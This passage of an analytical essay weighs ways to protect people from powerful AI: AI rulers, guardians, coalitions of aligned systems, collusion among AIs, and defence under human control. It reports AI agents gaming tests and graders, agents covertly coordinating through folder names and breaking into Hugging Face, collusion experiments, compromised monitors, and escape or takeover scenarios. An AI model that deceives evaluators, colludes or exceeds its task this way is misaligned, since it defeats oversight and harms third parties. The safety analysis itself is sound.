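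Developers have made today's models reasonably well behaved largely by trial and error on earlier ones, and they could learn from a dominant AI's predecessors in the same way. But none of those predecessors would have been able to overpower everyone, so their good behaviour would be incomplete evidence of how an AI with that power would behave.

Tests may not show whether an AI is aligned. Rendall and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra among other sources, say that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned AI passes any given test 90 percent of the time, while an aligned one always passes. After one pass, the chance that the AI is misaligned is still about 18 percent. After ten independent passes, it is 8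 percent. But if a misaligned AI can recognise every test and so pass them all, the chance stays at 20 percent.

Developers' recent experience with their strongest models doesn't inspire much confidence either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Rendall and colleagues treat this as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. Developers can learn from a failure like this and try again, but nobody could withdraw a dominant AI that broke its rules in the same way.

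Researchers still disagree about how likely a dangerous failure is. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. An AI can seek power without being able to take over the world, so this was not a forecast of catastrophe. But one system might become dominant well before 2043, and a developer in a hurry will have less time to look for faults.

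Rendall and colleagues also argue that a successful alignment effort could make governments and companies complacent, and that leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's. If so, a dominant AI is more likely to obey a few people than to act for everyone.

### Would a few people rule well?

Most people find the idea of one person in command of a superintelligence frightening. Some writers on AI safety think the fear is exaggerated. They argue roughly as follows:

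1. Most people wish others more good than harm.
2. Past rulers mostly did harm because they wanted labour or land, feared for their own safety or believed bad information.
3. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would need nobody's labour, fear no rival and have an honest adviser.
4. People who are safe and well informed tend to become better over time.
5. So one person, or a few, would probably rule well in the end.

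On this view, such a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo to get rubber, but a ruler with endless robots would have no reason to do that. Many deaths under dictatorships came from famines after officials misled their superiors, and a competent AI could prevent those mistakes. The ruler might start out vain or narrow-minded, but would have centuries to change.

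Critics answer that people have usually fared worse the less they could resist. Leopold treated Belgians well, who had some power over him, while he was destroying lives in the Congo. A ruler who doesn't need people has no particular reason to keep them, and might prefer to create more pleasing beings. Even a well-meaning ruler could force a religion or an ideology on everyone. The AI might not be an honest adviser either, because rulers tend to prefer advisers who agree with them, and an obedient AI would flatter its controllers if they told it to.

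The critics add that if several such rulers compete, those that devote the fewest resources to their subjects will probably win. The optimists partly agree, and see this as a reason to have only one ruler.

Both sides would prefer an AI aligned to human values, or no superintelligence at all. If neither is available, they disagree about whether it is worse for a few people to control AI or for many people to have AI that can invent new weapons.

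They disagree about whether, if neither is available, it is worse for a few people to control AI or for many people to have AI that can invent new weapons.

The optimists' second premise is only half right. Greed and fear explain much past cruelty, but removing them would not give a ruler a reason to care about people. Their third premise describes a ruler whose power is already secure, but anyone likely to reach that position will have come through a fierce struggle, which favours ruthless people. The ruler also decides whether to listen to honest advice, and could make the adviser more agreeable with a single order.

 

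Even optimists put the risk of a terrible ruler at perhaps 1 to 10 percent. Whether to accept that risk depends on the alternative. If each party with a devastating weapon has a 0.1 percent chance of attacking each year, as assumed earlier, ten parties would take about five years to reach a 5 percent risk of attack. With 1,000 parties, a single ruler would look safer within the first year. Better defences or a less optimistic view of rulers would favour wider access.

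Sharing control among a few people could lower the risk. If 5 percent of likely rulers are terrible and three people must agree on every order, the chance that all three are terrible is about 1 in 8,000. This assumes their characters are independent, but people who reach power together are often alike. One of them might also push the others out.

Even a kind AI ruler would provide for people's welfare without giving them a secure claim to govern themselves. They would have human standing only if the AI irreversibly gave up the power to overrule them.

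### The five tests and the four questions

The three versions are about equally strong, but they differ in who can misuse that strength and for how long.

| | AI ruler | Obedient AI | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Can defeat any rival | Can defeat any rival | Can defeat any rival it finds early enough |
| Lasting motive | Lasts as long as its values | Lasts until its controllers or their wishes change | Lasts until the handover, if its goals hold |
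| A promise others believe | Attackers must believe it cares about people | Attackers must believe its controllers care | Attackers must believe it will enforce its ban |
| Action in time | Likely | Likely, if the controllers don't delay | Likely against rival AI, but not against other threats |
| Restraint | Depends on its values | Depends on its controllers | Depends on the limits in its goals |
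| Who holds the final force? | The AI | The controllers | The AI |
| Who can remove them? | Nobody | Nobody outside the group | Nobody before the handover |
| How many people must consent to an abuse? | None | One or a few | None, if the AI misreads its goals |
| Can people end the arrangement? | Only if the AI agrees | Only if the controllers agree | Only at the handover, if it happens |

An AI ruler with the right values would protect people best, since it would stop both hostile AI and human tyrants, but people would also be least able to correct its mistakes. With an obedient AI, the controllers can correct technical mistakes, but everyone else depends on their goodwill. An obedient AI would do better on all four questions if an elected body controlled it and it refused orders from anyone who tried to bypass that body.

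A guardian leaves people the most room to govern themselves if it keeps to its narrow job. Its weak point is the handover, when it has to give up power. Goertzel argues that a guardian would have no reason to become greedy, because the saying that power corrupts is about human psychology. That may be true, but a guardian could also stay in power because it had misunderstood its goals. Goertzel would tell it to keep an open mind about whether it had, but admits that it might misinterpret that instruction too.

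People could insist on the handover if they kept control of something the guardian needed, such as its power supply. Goertzel's design includes no such control. Adding it would create a new danger, because anyone who seized the power supply could switch off people's only protector.

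## A coalition of human-aligned systems

Several AI systems that each protected humans might be safer than one, because the others could stop any system that turned out to have bad values. If they also acted together against any system that attacked people, they would form a coalition. This goes further than a balance of power, in which strong parties keep any one of them from dominating the rest but may care nothing for anyone weaker.

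### The partitions of Poland

In 1771 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria threatened to fight rather than let Russia keep its conquests along the Danube. Frederick II of Prussia, Russia's ally, did not want that war. He promoted a settlement in which all three powers took land from Poland instead. The quarrel was over Ottoman land, but in 1772 Poland lost about 30 percent of its territory, and the three powers stayed at peace with one another.

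Prussia signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790. When Russia invaded two years later, Prussia declined to help, and in 1793 Russia and Prussia each took another piece of Poland. Austria got nothing that time, but it joined them in the third partition in 1795, which divided what was left.

The balance of power kept the peace fairly well among the strong states that partitioned Poland. When one state gained territory, the others demanded compensation, and they took it in Polish land. AI systems of similar strength could settle their disputes in the same way, by taking from humans.

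Members of a coalition resist when anyone harms humans, even if all the strong parties, themselves included, would share the gains equally. This differs from a balance of power, where the parties resist when one of them gains too much.

### How many aligned systems would be enough?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that a single superintelligence will shape the future, which they call the polarity problem. To explain why it matters, they imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humans are safe about one time in ten. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will share those values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably do better in the second case, as long as the aligned AIs form a "critical mass".

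The safety of a world with many AIs depends heavily on how many of them must be aligned to protect people. Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned. There is a 65 percent chance that at least one is aligned, a 26 percent chance that at least two are, and a 7 percent chance that at least three are. Ten AIs are therefore safer than one if two aligned AIs can protect people, but less safe if it takes three.

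Having more AIs makes the outcome more certain, but not necessarily better. Among 100 such AIs, there is about a 98 percent chance that at least five are aligned, but only a 0.2 percent chance that at least 20 are. People are therefore almost certainly safe if five aligned AIs are enough to protect them, and almost certainly not if it takes 20.

The number of aligned AIs needed to protect people depends first on their strength, since one with half the world's computing power may matter more than 50 small ones. It also depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether the aligned AIs can recognise one another. If the unaligned AIs distrust each other, a small aligned group could protect people by choosing which side to support, as small parties do in a divided parliament. The aligned group may need to be stronger than all the unaligned AIs together if they unite.

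The thought experiment also assumes that the AIs are aligned independently. If one developer trained all ten the same way, they would probably all be aligned or all misaligned, and people would be back to a chance of about one in ten.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that many AIs could also fight long wars in which humans die as bystanders. Suppose a coalition would protect people half the time if there were no war, and a war would always be fatal to them. Many AIs would then be safer than one unless the chance of war was above 80 percent. They tentatively conclude that, on balance, humanity should prefer several superintelligences.

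Several AIs also have to survive long enough to form a coalition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race. Let A be the time that the first powerful AI needs to prepare an attack on its rivals, D the time that the second AI needs to prepare a defence, and L how far the second lags behind the first. The first AI ends up alone if

A < L + D.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 10, and the second AI lags the first by 15 days, the defence is ready after 25 days and both AIs survive. But recent AI models have led Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks at a time. With that lag and the same defence, the first AI wins unless its attack takes more than 59 days to prepare. This attack-and-defence model may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can and that the two cannot make a deal.

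### Competition within the coalition

The coalition's members also have to stay aligned. In the tipping-point model from Mohseni's Proposition 7, AI monitors can keep misaligned systems from spreading only while enough of the monitors are themselves aligned. The share needed depends on how often honest monitors catch offenders. Suppose aligned systems leave humans 5 percent of their resources, and an offender that is caught loses half of its own. If honest monitors would catch 20 percent of offenders, misaligned systems die out only while they make up less than half the population. If honest monitors would catch only 10 percent, an offender's expected loss is at most the 5 percent that aligned systems give up, and even one misaligned monitor pushes it lower. Misaligned systems then take over, however few there are at the start.

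People might not notice for a while. If monitors would catch 20 percent of offenders when all monitors are honest, but 60 percent of monitors are misaligned, they catch 8 percent. An offender's expected loss is then 4 percent of its resources. A misaligned system keeps 96 percent of its resources and an aligned one keeps 95 percent, so the balance shifts toward misaligned systems by only about 1 percent in each round of growth.

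Outside monitoring, which Mohseni recommends, has no such tipping point. If monitors always catch 20 percent of offenders, the expected loss stays at 10 percent, and the misaligned share of the population shrinks even when it starts at 90 percent. Mohseni also counts it as punishment when developers retire a bad model or customers leave it. Today developers decide which models to copy, so if they can tell which ones behave well, they can favour those, much as farmers breed tame animals.

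In Mohseni's model, one well-aligned AI is not enough to protect people, because helping humans is a public good among the AIs that value human welfare. When one of them gives resources to humans, the others get what they want without giving anything, so each would prefer that another AI gave.

Suppose AI A wants humans to have 10 percent of all resources and AI B wants them to have 3 percent, while humans need 5 percent to be as well off as before AI. Each AI starts with half of the total. A gives humans the full 10 percent out of its own half. B gives nothing, because humans already have more than B wants for them. A keeps 40 percent and B keeps 50, so B grows faster. Eventually A's entire share falls below 10 percent, and A gives all of it to humans while B keeps growing. Humans end up with the 3 percent that B wants them to have, which is less than the 5 percent they need. The same thing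 happens, but later, if B starts with 1 percent.

Mohseni finds an exception when all the AIs care equally, because each can then give the same fraction and none outgrows the rest. A coalition might get the same result by requiring equal contributions and punishing members that refuse, as a state does with taxes, but it would again need monitors that catch enough offenders.

Mohseni also simulated competition among five kinds of AI, ranging from indifferent to almost perfectly aligned. The two most aligned kinds began with 80 percent of the resources, and only they acted as monitors. The simulation runs from time 0, when AI depends heavily on humans, to time 1, when it doesn't need them at all. Humans on average fall below their old standard of living at time 0.75 if the mix of AIs never changes, at 0.68 with slow competition, and at 0.29 with fast competition. A large aligned majority at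 the start did not prevent the decline, though the exact times mean little because Mohseni chose the speeds and made detection harder as AI became more capable.

### Can people keep AI systems from colluding?

Monitors are useless if they secretly cooperate with the systems they watch. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can prevent this by design, even if they trust none of the systems individually. He has in mind AI systems that answer questions or carry out limited tasks. Some would propose plans, others would look for faults in them, and humans would choose. He lists conditions that make collusion harder:

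- There are many systems, so a plot has to include more of them.
- The plot fails if even one system exposes it.
- The systems have different histories and opposed objectives.
- They can communicate only through a few narrow channels.
- They make single decisions instead of dealing with each other repeatedly.
- They lack shared knowledge of the facts that matter for a plot.

Drexler thinks developers would often choose such designs anyway, because a varied set of critics catches more mistakes.

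Having more plotters can make a plot against humans easier to break up, because each expects a smaller share. Suppose 20 AIs plan to take property worth 100 from humans and divide it equally, with an 80 percent chance of success. Each has an expected gain of 4, so if humans reliably offer more than 4 to the first AI that exposes the plot, a selfish member does better by exposing it. With only two plotters, the reward would have to exceed 40.

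The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that minds much smarter than people would anticipate such schemes. He thinks it is hubris to expect humans to stop 20 such minds from cooperating if all of them would benefit. Each could model how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. The AIs would make this bargain without humans, who could not understand them well enough to take part.

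AIs could have reason to cooperate against humans even if their goals differed. Suppose two AIs want to do completely different things with the world, and each values its own control at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If humans switch both off, each gets 0. If the AIs overpower humans together and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5. This reason to cooperate would disappear only if their goals were exact opposites, so that each gained whatever the other lost.

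One answer to Yudkowsky is that an AI could just as well ally with humans against another AI, if humans had enough to offer. Another is that AIs that care about people have more in common with each other than AIs with unrelated goals do, so they might form the stronger alliance. They might also correct one another's faults. If two AIs both wanted to keep humans alive, but one wanted to dull their pleasures and the other wanted to intensify them, the two could agree to keep humans alive and leave their pleasures alone.

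Drexler answered that he needs only one arrangement that prevents collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail do not refute him. Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep fairly weak AI systems from cooperating, but he doubted that those systems could do anything useful enough before much stronger ones arrived. Drexler would have the weaker systems help design defences.

Drexler and Yudkowsky may each be right about the systems he has in mind, but guardians would be more like Yudkowsky's. They would have to recognise an attacker, tell each other about it and respond together, and each would need to trust the others to keep their word next time. Hurwicz's chain of guardians also works only because the guardians expect to deal with one another again. So a coalition needs the open communication and repeated dealings that Drexler wants to remove. If people made its members unable to conspire,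 they would also make them unable to protect anyone, so people would have to rely much more on the members' values.

### What AI systems have already done together

OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a large scale before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how this happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they carried out for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI, and their evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

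OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on tests that included ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered that they could leave messages in folder names on a shared server, and about 1,200 did so. They soon worked out how to forge the hidden data, but they believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the grader worked.

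In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, some agents became managers, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own task but would give the group useful information. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined it. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. One agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. A refusal like that protects people only if the agent also warns them or stops the others.

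The incident shows that two of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion, having many agents and trying to isolate them, are not enough on their own. Most of his other conditions were missing. The agents dealt with each other repeatedly, and one agent's refusal could not stop the attack. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be why agents often understood each other's cryptic messages at once.

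But these agents were trying to pass a test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would join an attack meant to hurt people. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may have made them more willing to take orders from each other. For one of the models, OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that would probably have blocked much of the hacking.

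The investigation faced Mohseni's problem with monitors. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the attackers. They noticed no lies in its analysis but, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), were not confident they would have detected any. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thinks that will probably change.

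Experiments on smaller groups also suggest that many models collude readily. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models in four-player games a secret advantage, such as a private channel to one other player, and told them that it was unfair to everyone else. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98 percent of the time. The other two always refused, but when a neutral description replaced the warning, one accepted the private channel 58 percent of the time and the other accepted it every time. Someone trying to corrupt a guardian would presumably use the neutral description.

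Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, gave groups of agents a shared task and let two of them talk in private. Most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude, although nobody had told them to. Some of this was mild, as when one agent suggested that the two avoid choosing the same job. The researchers also found "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but often go on to act as the group would want. A monitor that reads only messages could therefore flag agents that do no harm, while one that looks only at actions would miss plots that happened to fail.

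### Failures with a shared cause

Guardians can also fail together without plotting. Suppose five guardians protect people as long as a majority of them work, and each fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. Three or more fail at once in only 0.9 percent of cases. Now add a 5 percent chance of something that disables all five, such as a flaw in a training method that they share. The chance that protection fails becomes

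0.05 + 0.95 × 0.009 ≈ 0.06.

This is only a little better than a single guardian that fails 10 percent of the time. Adding more guardians hardly helps. With nine, the chance that a majority fails independently falls to 0.09 percent, but the total chance of failure is still about 5 percent because the shared cause remains.

People can reduce the risk that their AI guardians all fail together by using guardians from different developers, with different training data and methods. But rival developers train their models on much of the same text and borrow each other's techniques, which limits the benefit. If they all used a method that only taught models to appear aligned, every guardian could fail in the same crisis.

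Too much variety is also a problem because guardians with different values may disagree about what counts as harming humans. One might see a government's takeover of farmland as theft, and another as a legitimate decision by elected leaders. Ideally, the guardians would agree on what they are protecting but make different mistakes.

### When the protectors rule together

A coalition strong enough to defeat any attacker could also overrule any human government. If it made all its major decisions jointly and nobody could oppose it, it would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, and people would be subject to its unchecked power however many systems belonged to it.

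The number of members that must agree before the coalition uses force affects this danger. Suppose again that there are five. Each has a 10 percent chance of failing to act when people need protection, and a 10 percent chance of supporting an abuse when one is possible. If all these chances are independent, the results are:

| Members that must agree | Chance that protection fails | Chance that an abuse goes ahead |
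|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Requiring unanimity prevents nearly all abuse, but it leaves people unprotected whenever one member fails or is the attacker, as the guarantee of Luxembourg did. If any member can act alone, protection is very reliable but abuse is likely. A majority rule limits both risks fairly well, though flaws shared by the members would make both abuse and failed protection more likely. Any of these rules matters only if the members cannot use decisive force without each other. For example, each might hold one part of the authorisation that a weapon needs.

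A coalition could be as strong as a single dominant AI, but only while enough of its members fight. Corrupting one member would not necessarily destroy the coalition's motive to protect people, as corrupting a sole guardian would. The greater danger is that this motive weakens gradually, because each member gains by leaving the defense to the others. Attackers who know this may not believe the coalition's promise to protect people. The promise would be more believable if every member promised to act even when the others did not, as Belgium's guarantors did, and if the coalition punished members that failed to act.

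Speed should be less of a problem for AI guardians than for states. After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others abandoned what they were doing and joined the attack within hours. Guardians might gather against an attacker just as fast if they could quickly agree on who the attacker was.

A coalition could most improve on a single ruler by restraining abuses of power. Its members jointly control the final force, so they can stop or remove one that abuses its power. If the systems are independent and not copies of one model, an abuse would need the consent of several of them. But people could not remove the coalition, and they could end the arrangement only if enough members agreed. If the members decided together to take what humans have, people would be in the same position as Poland when its neighbors partitioned it.

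Humans might avoid this by joining the coalition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence as members of larger alliances. These states usually contribute something, such as a harbour, a base or a vote in an international body, and humans would also need to contribute something the AI systems could not easily replace. The coalition could give people a veto over any use of force against them, but the veto would protect them only while some members were willing to enforce it against the rest.

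## Defensive AI under human control

Defensive AI would not have to value people to protect them, as the members of a coalition would, because people would decide when and how to use it. The AI would supply the speed and skill. Developers would align it to follow instructions, so people could correct it or switch it off if it went wrong. But people would have to make good decisions fast enough for the defence to work.

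### Police, armour and a network of labs

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a 2019 argument between the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell about whether a machine would resist being switched off. LeCun thought designers could easily prevent this. If they failed, he argued, a second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. LeCun's co-author Tony Zador suggested "protector robots", an idea Russell called "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, took Russell to mean that the protectors would have weapons and could be misaligned too. LeCun replied that defensive AI would resemble the police, not the military, and would have jurisdiction over AI systems but not over people.

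Police forces usually outmatch the criminals they face, and they can spend months investigating a crime. A defender against powerful AI might have neither advantage. LeCun's rule about specialised machines also applies better to chess than to this contest, because a defender has to anticipate everything a general-purpose attacker might try.

AI systems are also hard to police without policing people. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) points out that an AI's owner might want it to seize power, or might not believe that it was dangerous. Stopping the AI would then mean overruling its owner. An AI police force could do this only after the system had broken a law, and only on its own state's territory. A private security AI would have few rights outside its clients' servers, and an AI army that acted abroad might start a war. If an AI could gain power through lawful persuasion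 alone, the police would have no grounds to intervene.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers making attacks fail to pursuing attackers. He calls his programme d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, describes it as building technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power. He thinks these two aims support each other because communities can look after themselves when defence is easy. Otherwise, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. If people spread technology widely but neglect defence, a self-appointed protector may take power permanently. Building defences under a single authority also carries a risk, since that authority may become the danger.

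Air filters, rapid vaccines and secure software are typical d/acc technologies. They protect people no matter who attacks, and nobody has to entrust an army to the person who installs them. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves.

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) called for a network of independent non-profit labs in several democracies that would develop AI to defend humanity against rogue AI. Governments would pay for most of it, and an umbrella organisation would coordinate the labs and set safety standards. The rules would forbid the labs to use their AI for military or economic dominance. If one lab accidentally created a rogue AI, the others could oppose it with AI that was at least as capable. Bengio wanted non-profits because investors would push a company to win market share and keep its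 discoveries from other labs.

Buterin and Bengio disagree about secrecy. Bengio would have the labs share their methods with one another but not with the public, since a rogue AI could read anything they published and plan around it. Buterin wants defensive tools to be open so that everybody can use and check them. The best policy probably depends on the tool. An attacker gains little from knowing how an air filter works, but could learn a lot from a detection system's rules. The problem with Bengio's approach is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a secret lab is building only defences.

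### A defence, step by step

A defence against an attack already under way has five steps:

1. Detect: AI notices something unusual, such as an unfamiliar program copying itself between servers.
2. Attribute: it works out which system is responsible and who owns that system.
3. Decide: a person with the authority to do so chooses a response.
4. Respond: AI disconnects machines, blocks accounts or disables the attacker.
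5. Repair: people and AI close the weakness, restore lost data and look for hidden copies of the attacker.

Human approval slows the decision most, but it can also slow the other steps. Attribution may require another company or government to open its records, and owners may have to agree to take machines offline before anyone can repair them.

Suppose AI needs 10 minutes to detect an attack, 20 to attribute it and 10 to respond, for a total of 40 minutes. An automatic defence could then stop an attacker that needs one hour to do permanent damage, but not if waiting for a human decision added two hours. Times like these are plausible, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours.

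But most alarms are false, which is a good reason to ask a human before acting on one. Suppose a defender examines a million suspicious events a year, of which ten are real attacks. It detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless events. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones, so only about 1 percent of its alarms are real. If the response to an alarm is to cut a hospital off from its network, a defender that acts without human approval could do far more damage than the attackers.

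A defence that waits for human decisions may lose, while one that acts alone is no longer under human control in the sense that made it attractive. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) expects that, under competition, civilisations in which humans take a back seat would outperform those that insist on human control. But he also credits people in the chain of command with preventing nuclear wars and saving lives during the Holocaust, and warns that a dictator with a robot army would face no such check.

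People could partly escape the dilemma by authorising some responses in advance. A defender might be allowed to isolate a suspicious server at once, because someone can reconnect it in minutes, but need approval to wipe the server or strike back at its owner. People would still set the rules and review what the defender had done. But attackers can learn the rules too. An attacker that wanted to disconnect a hospital could fake an attack on it so that the defender would isolate the hospital's servers.

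Another option is to have AI systems stop unless people act to keep them running. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests that industrial AI chips could run only if three major international bodies all signed an authorisation every week, at least one of them independent of any military. If any one refused, all the chips would stop. He would use this only in an emergency, to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two while people prepared. Defenders would not have to act faster than the attacker at every step. But an attack could run for up to a week before the last authorisation expired. The scheme would also switch off any defensive AI running on the same chips, because it cannot authorise one chip without authorising all of them.

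Passive protection avoids the dilemma. An air filter or a secure program works without anyone making a decision during the attack, because people made the decision when they installed it. This is a strong argument for Buterin's approach, although passive protection helps only against attacks that people foresaw.

### An adviser without goals

Even with plenty of time, the person deciding will depend on AI for the facts. If the defensive AI reports that a foreign data centre is launching an attack, and nobody can check the claim, the official who approves a strike has little real authority. Buterin compares a superintelligence under human orders to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. The adult could probably talk the child into signing a paper that set him free.

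Buterin proposes giving people their own AI advisers. In his response to AI 2027, he imagines a person who faces an AI persuader but has help from a slightly weaker AI loyal to them. If time is short, he thinks it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key company employees first. That would take far less work than equipping everyone. However, an adviser can have goals that its user doesn't know about.

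*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", an adviser that explains the world and estimates probabilities but does not pursue goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. It could help scientists with their research or help them build more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail, estimating how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is above a limit that people have set.

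People would have to set the guardrail's limit on the chance of serious harm very low. If the limit were one in 1,000 and agents took 10,000 actions a day, each just under it, the guardrail would allow them all and about ten serious harms would follow every day. With a limit of one in 100 million, the same number of actions would cause at most about one serious harm every 27 years. But the guardrail would then have to distinguish a one-in-100-million risk from a one-in-a-million risk, often for events that have never happened.

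An agent could also divide an attack into steps that each look harmless. Bengio wants the Scientist AI to have no memory of its own, so someone would have to give it the agent's history along with each proposed action. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio set up to build the system, intends the guardrail to examine the history of the AI systems it monitors.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises a mathematical argument that such a predictor would be very unlikely to develop hidden goals. Developers usually reward a model for answers that people approve of, which can teach it to flatter or manipulate them. LawZero would reward its predictor only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and not for what happens after it answers. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give many separate dishonest answers that fitted together, and training would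 penalise the errors this required.

LawZero presents this as a proof under stated assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems that take actions with the predictor's help. The last exclusion matters a lot here because a defensive AI has to take actions. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is partly why LawZero has recruited a prominent board.

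If the predictor works as planned, it could do much to solve the problem of the untrustworthy monitor. It would help much less against an attacker, because a guardrail restrains only AI systems whose owners have installed it.

### Why good AI systems might lose

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AI could still fail to stop AI that had escaped control. The argument has three main parts:

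1. Attack may be easier than defence.
2. People may not trust good AI enough to give it the powers and resources it needs.
3. Good AI will respect laws and other limits that bad AI ignores.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would close the gap. The remaining options are drastic ones, in which people could forcibly prevent everyone from building AGI, rely on friendly AI that they could no longer correct, or build an enormous defence after a catastrophe had changed their minds. Relying on such AI would mean giving up human control, so that option would belong with the dominant AI rulers rather than with this candidate.

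Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. According to Herd, Byrnes worries most about misaligned AI triggering a nuclear war before society has strengthened its defences. Herd thinks this is less likely, because he expects developers to succeed at aligning AI to instructions. He worries more about the people who give the instructions. Once many of them have AI that can improve itself, one may tell it to hide, secretly build robot factories and strike first. Decent people would hesitate to give such an order, so the worst person would have an advantage.

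A commenter objected that if the first attack wins, the first decent group to build AGI could use that advantage to stop anyone else from building it. Herd answered that this might be possible but so bloody that decent people would put it off until too late. He also thinks a handful of governments with such AI might keep the peace for a while, as nuclear states have. Both points are reasonable, but Herd's fear depends on an attacker being able to build a decisive force unnoticed, which would be hard if many other AI systems were looking for it.

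On the third part of Byrnes's argument, *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* agrees that the law puts defenders at a disadvantage, because an attacker can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people. But a defender who obeys the law can openly raise money, ask the authorities for help and tell the public what is happening. Legislators could give defenders more freedom, though people might then need protection from the defenders.

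A harder problem is that an attacker can choose the weakest part of a defence. Suppose there are five fields to attack, such as hacking and biology, and winning in any one is enough to take over. If four are perfectly protected and the defence of the fifth fails half the time, the attacker chooses the fifth and wins half the time. By contrast, if an attack had to get past three independent layers of protection that each stop 90 percent of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would succeed.

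*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* makes a related point about an AI that protects a house. If the AI waits for an attack, an enemy can cut off its electricity, so it has to watch the power supply, and then whatever the power supply depends on. Thiessen concludes that it would need to control a hugely outsized part of the world. Following Buterin's approach, solar panels and batteries would shorten this chain of dependencies. But they would not protect the house from a nuclear weapon, so somebody would still have to prevent the launch.

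Buterin answers this pessimism by arguing that other people's defences would improve too. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one version of it, a leading AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by then, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in people's buildings. Even a good chance of making an attack partly fail might deter an AI that is already powerful, because it has a lot to lose.

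Deterrence works much less well on an AI with nothing to lose. If a misaligned system expects its developer to replace it within months, it may try to escape even if it is likely to fail, because waiting means certain defeat. Such an attack might come from an AI only roughly as capable as humans, so people would be more likely to survive it and learn from it.

Buterin admits that his optimism depends on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security with systems that the leading AI doesn't control. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also be unable to persuade people that they don't need defences. The first condition may be the hardest to meet if AI designs the defences, because allied AI systems could secretly make them weak.

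A critic in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* doubted that people would build the defences in advance, noting that even after Covid-19, governments did not stop gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. This seems to me the more serious objection, since most of Buterin's proposals are useless until people install them.

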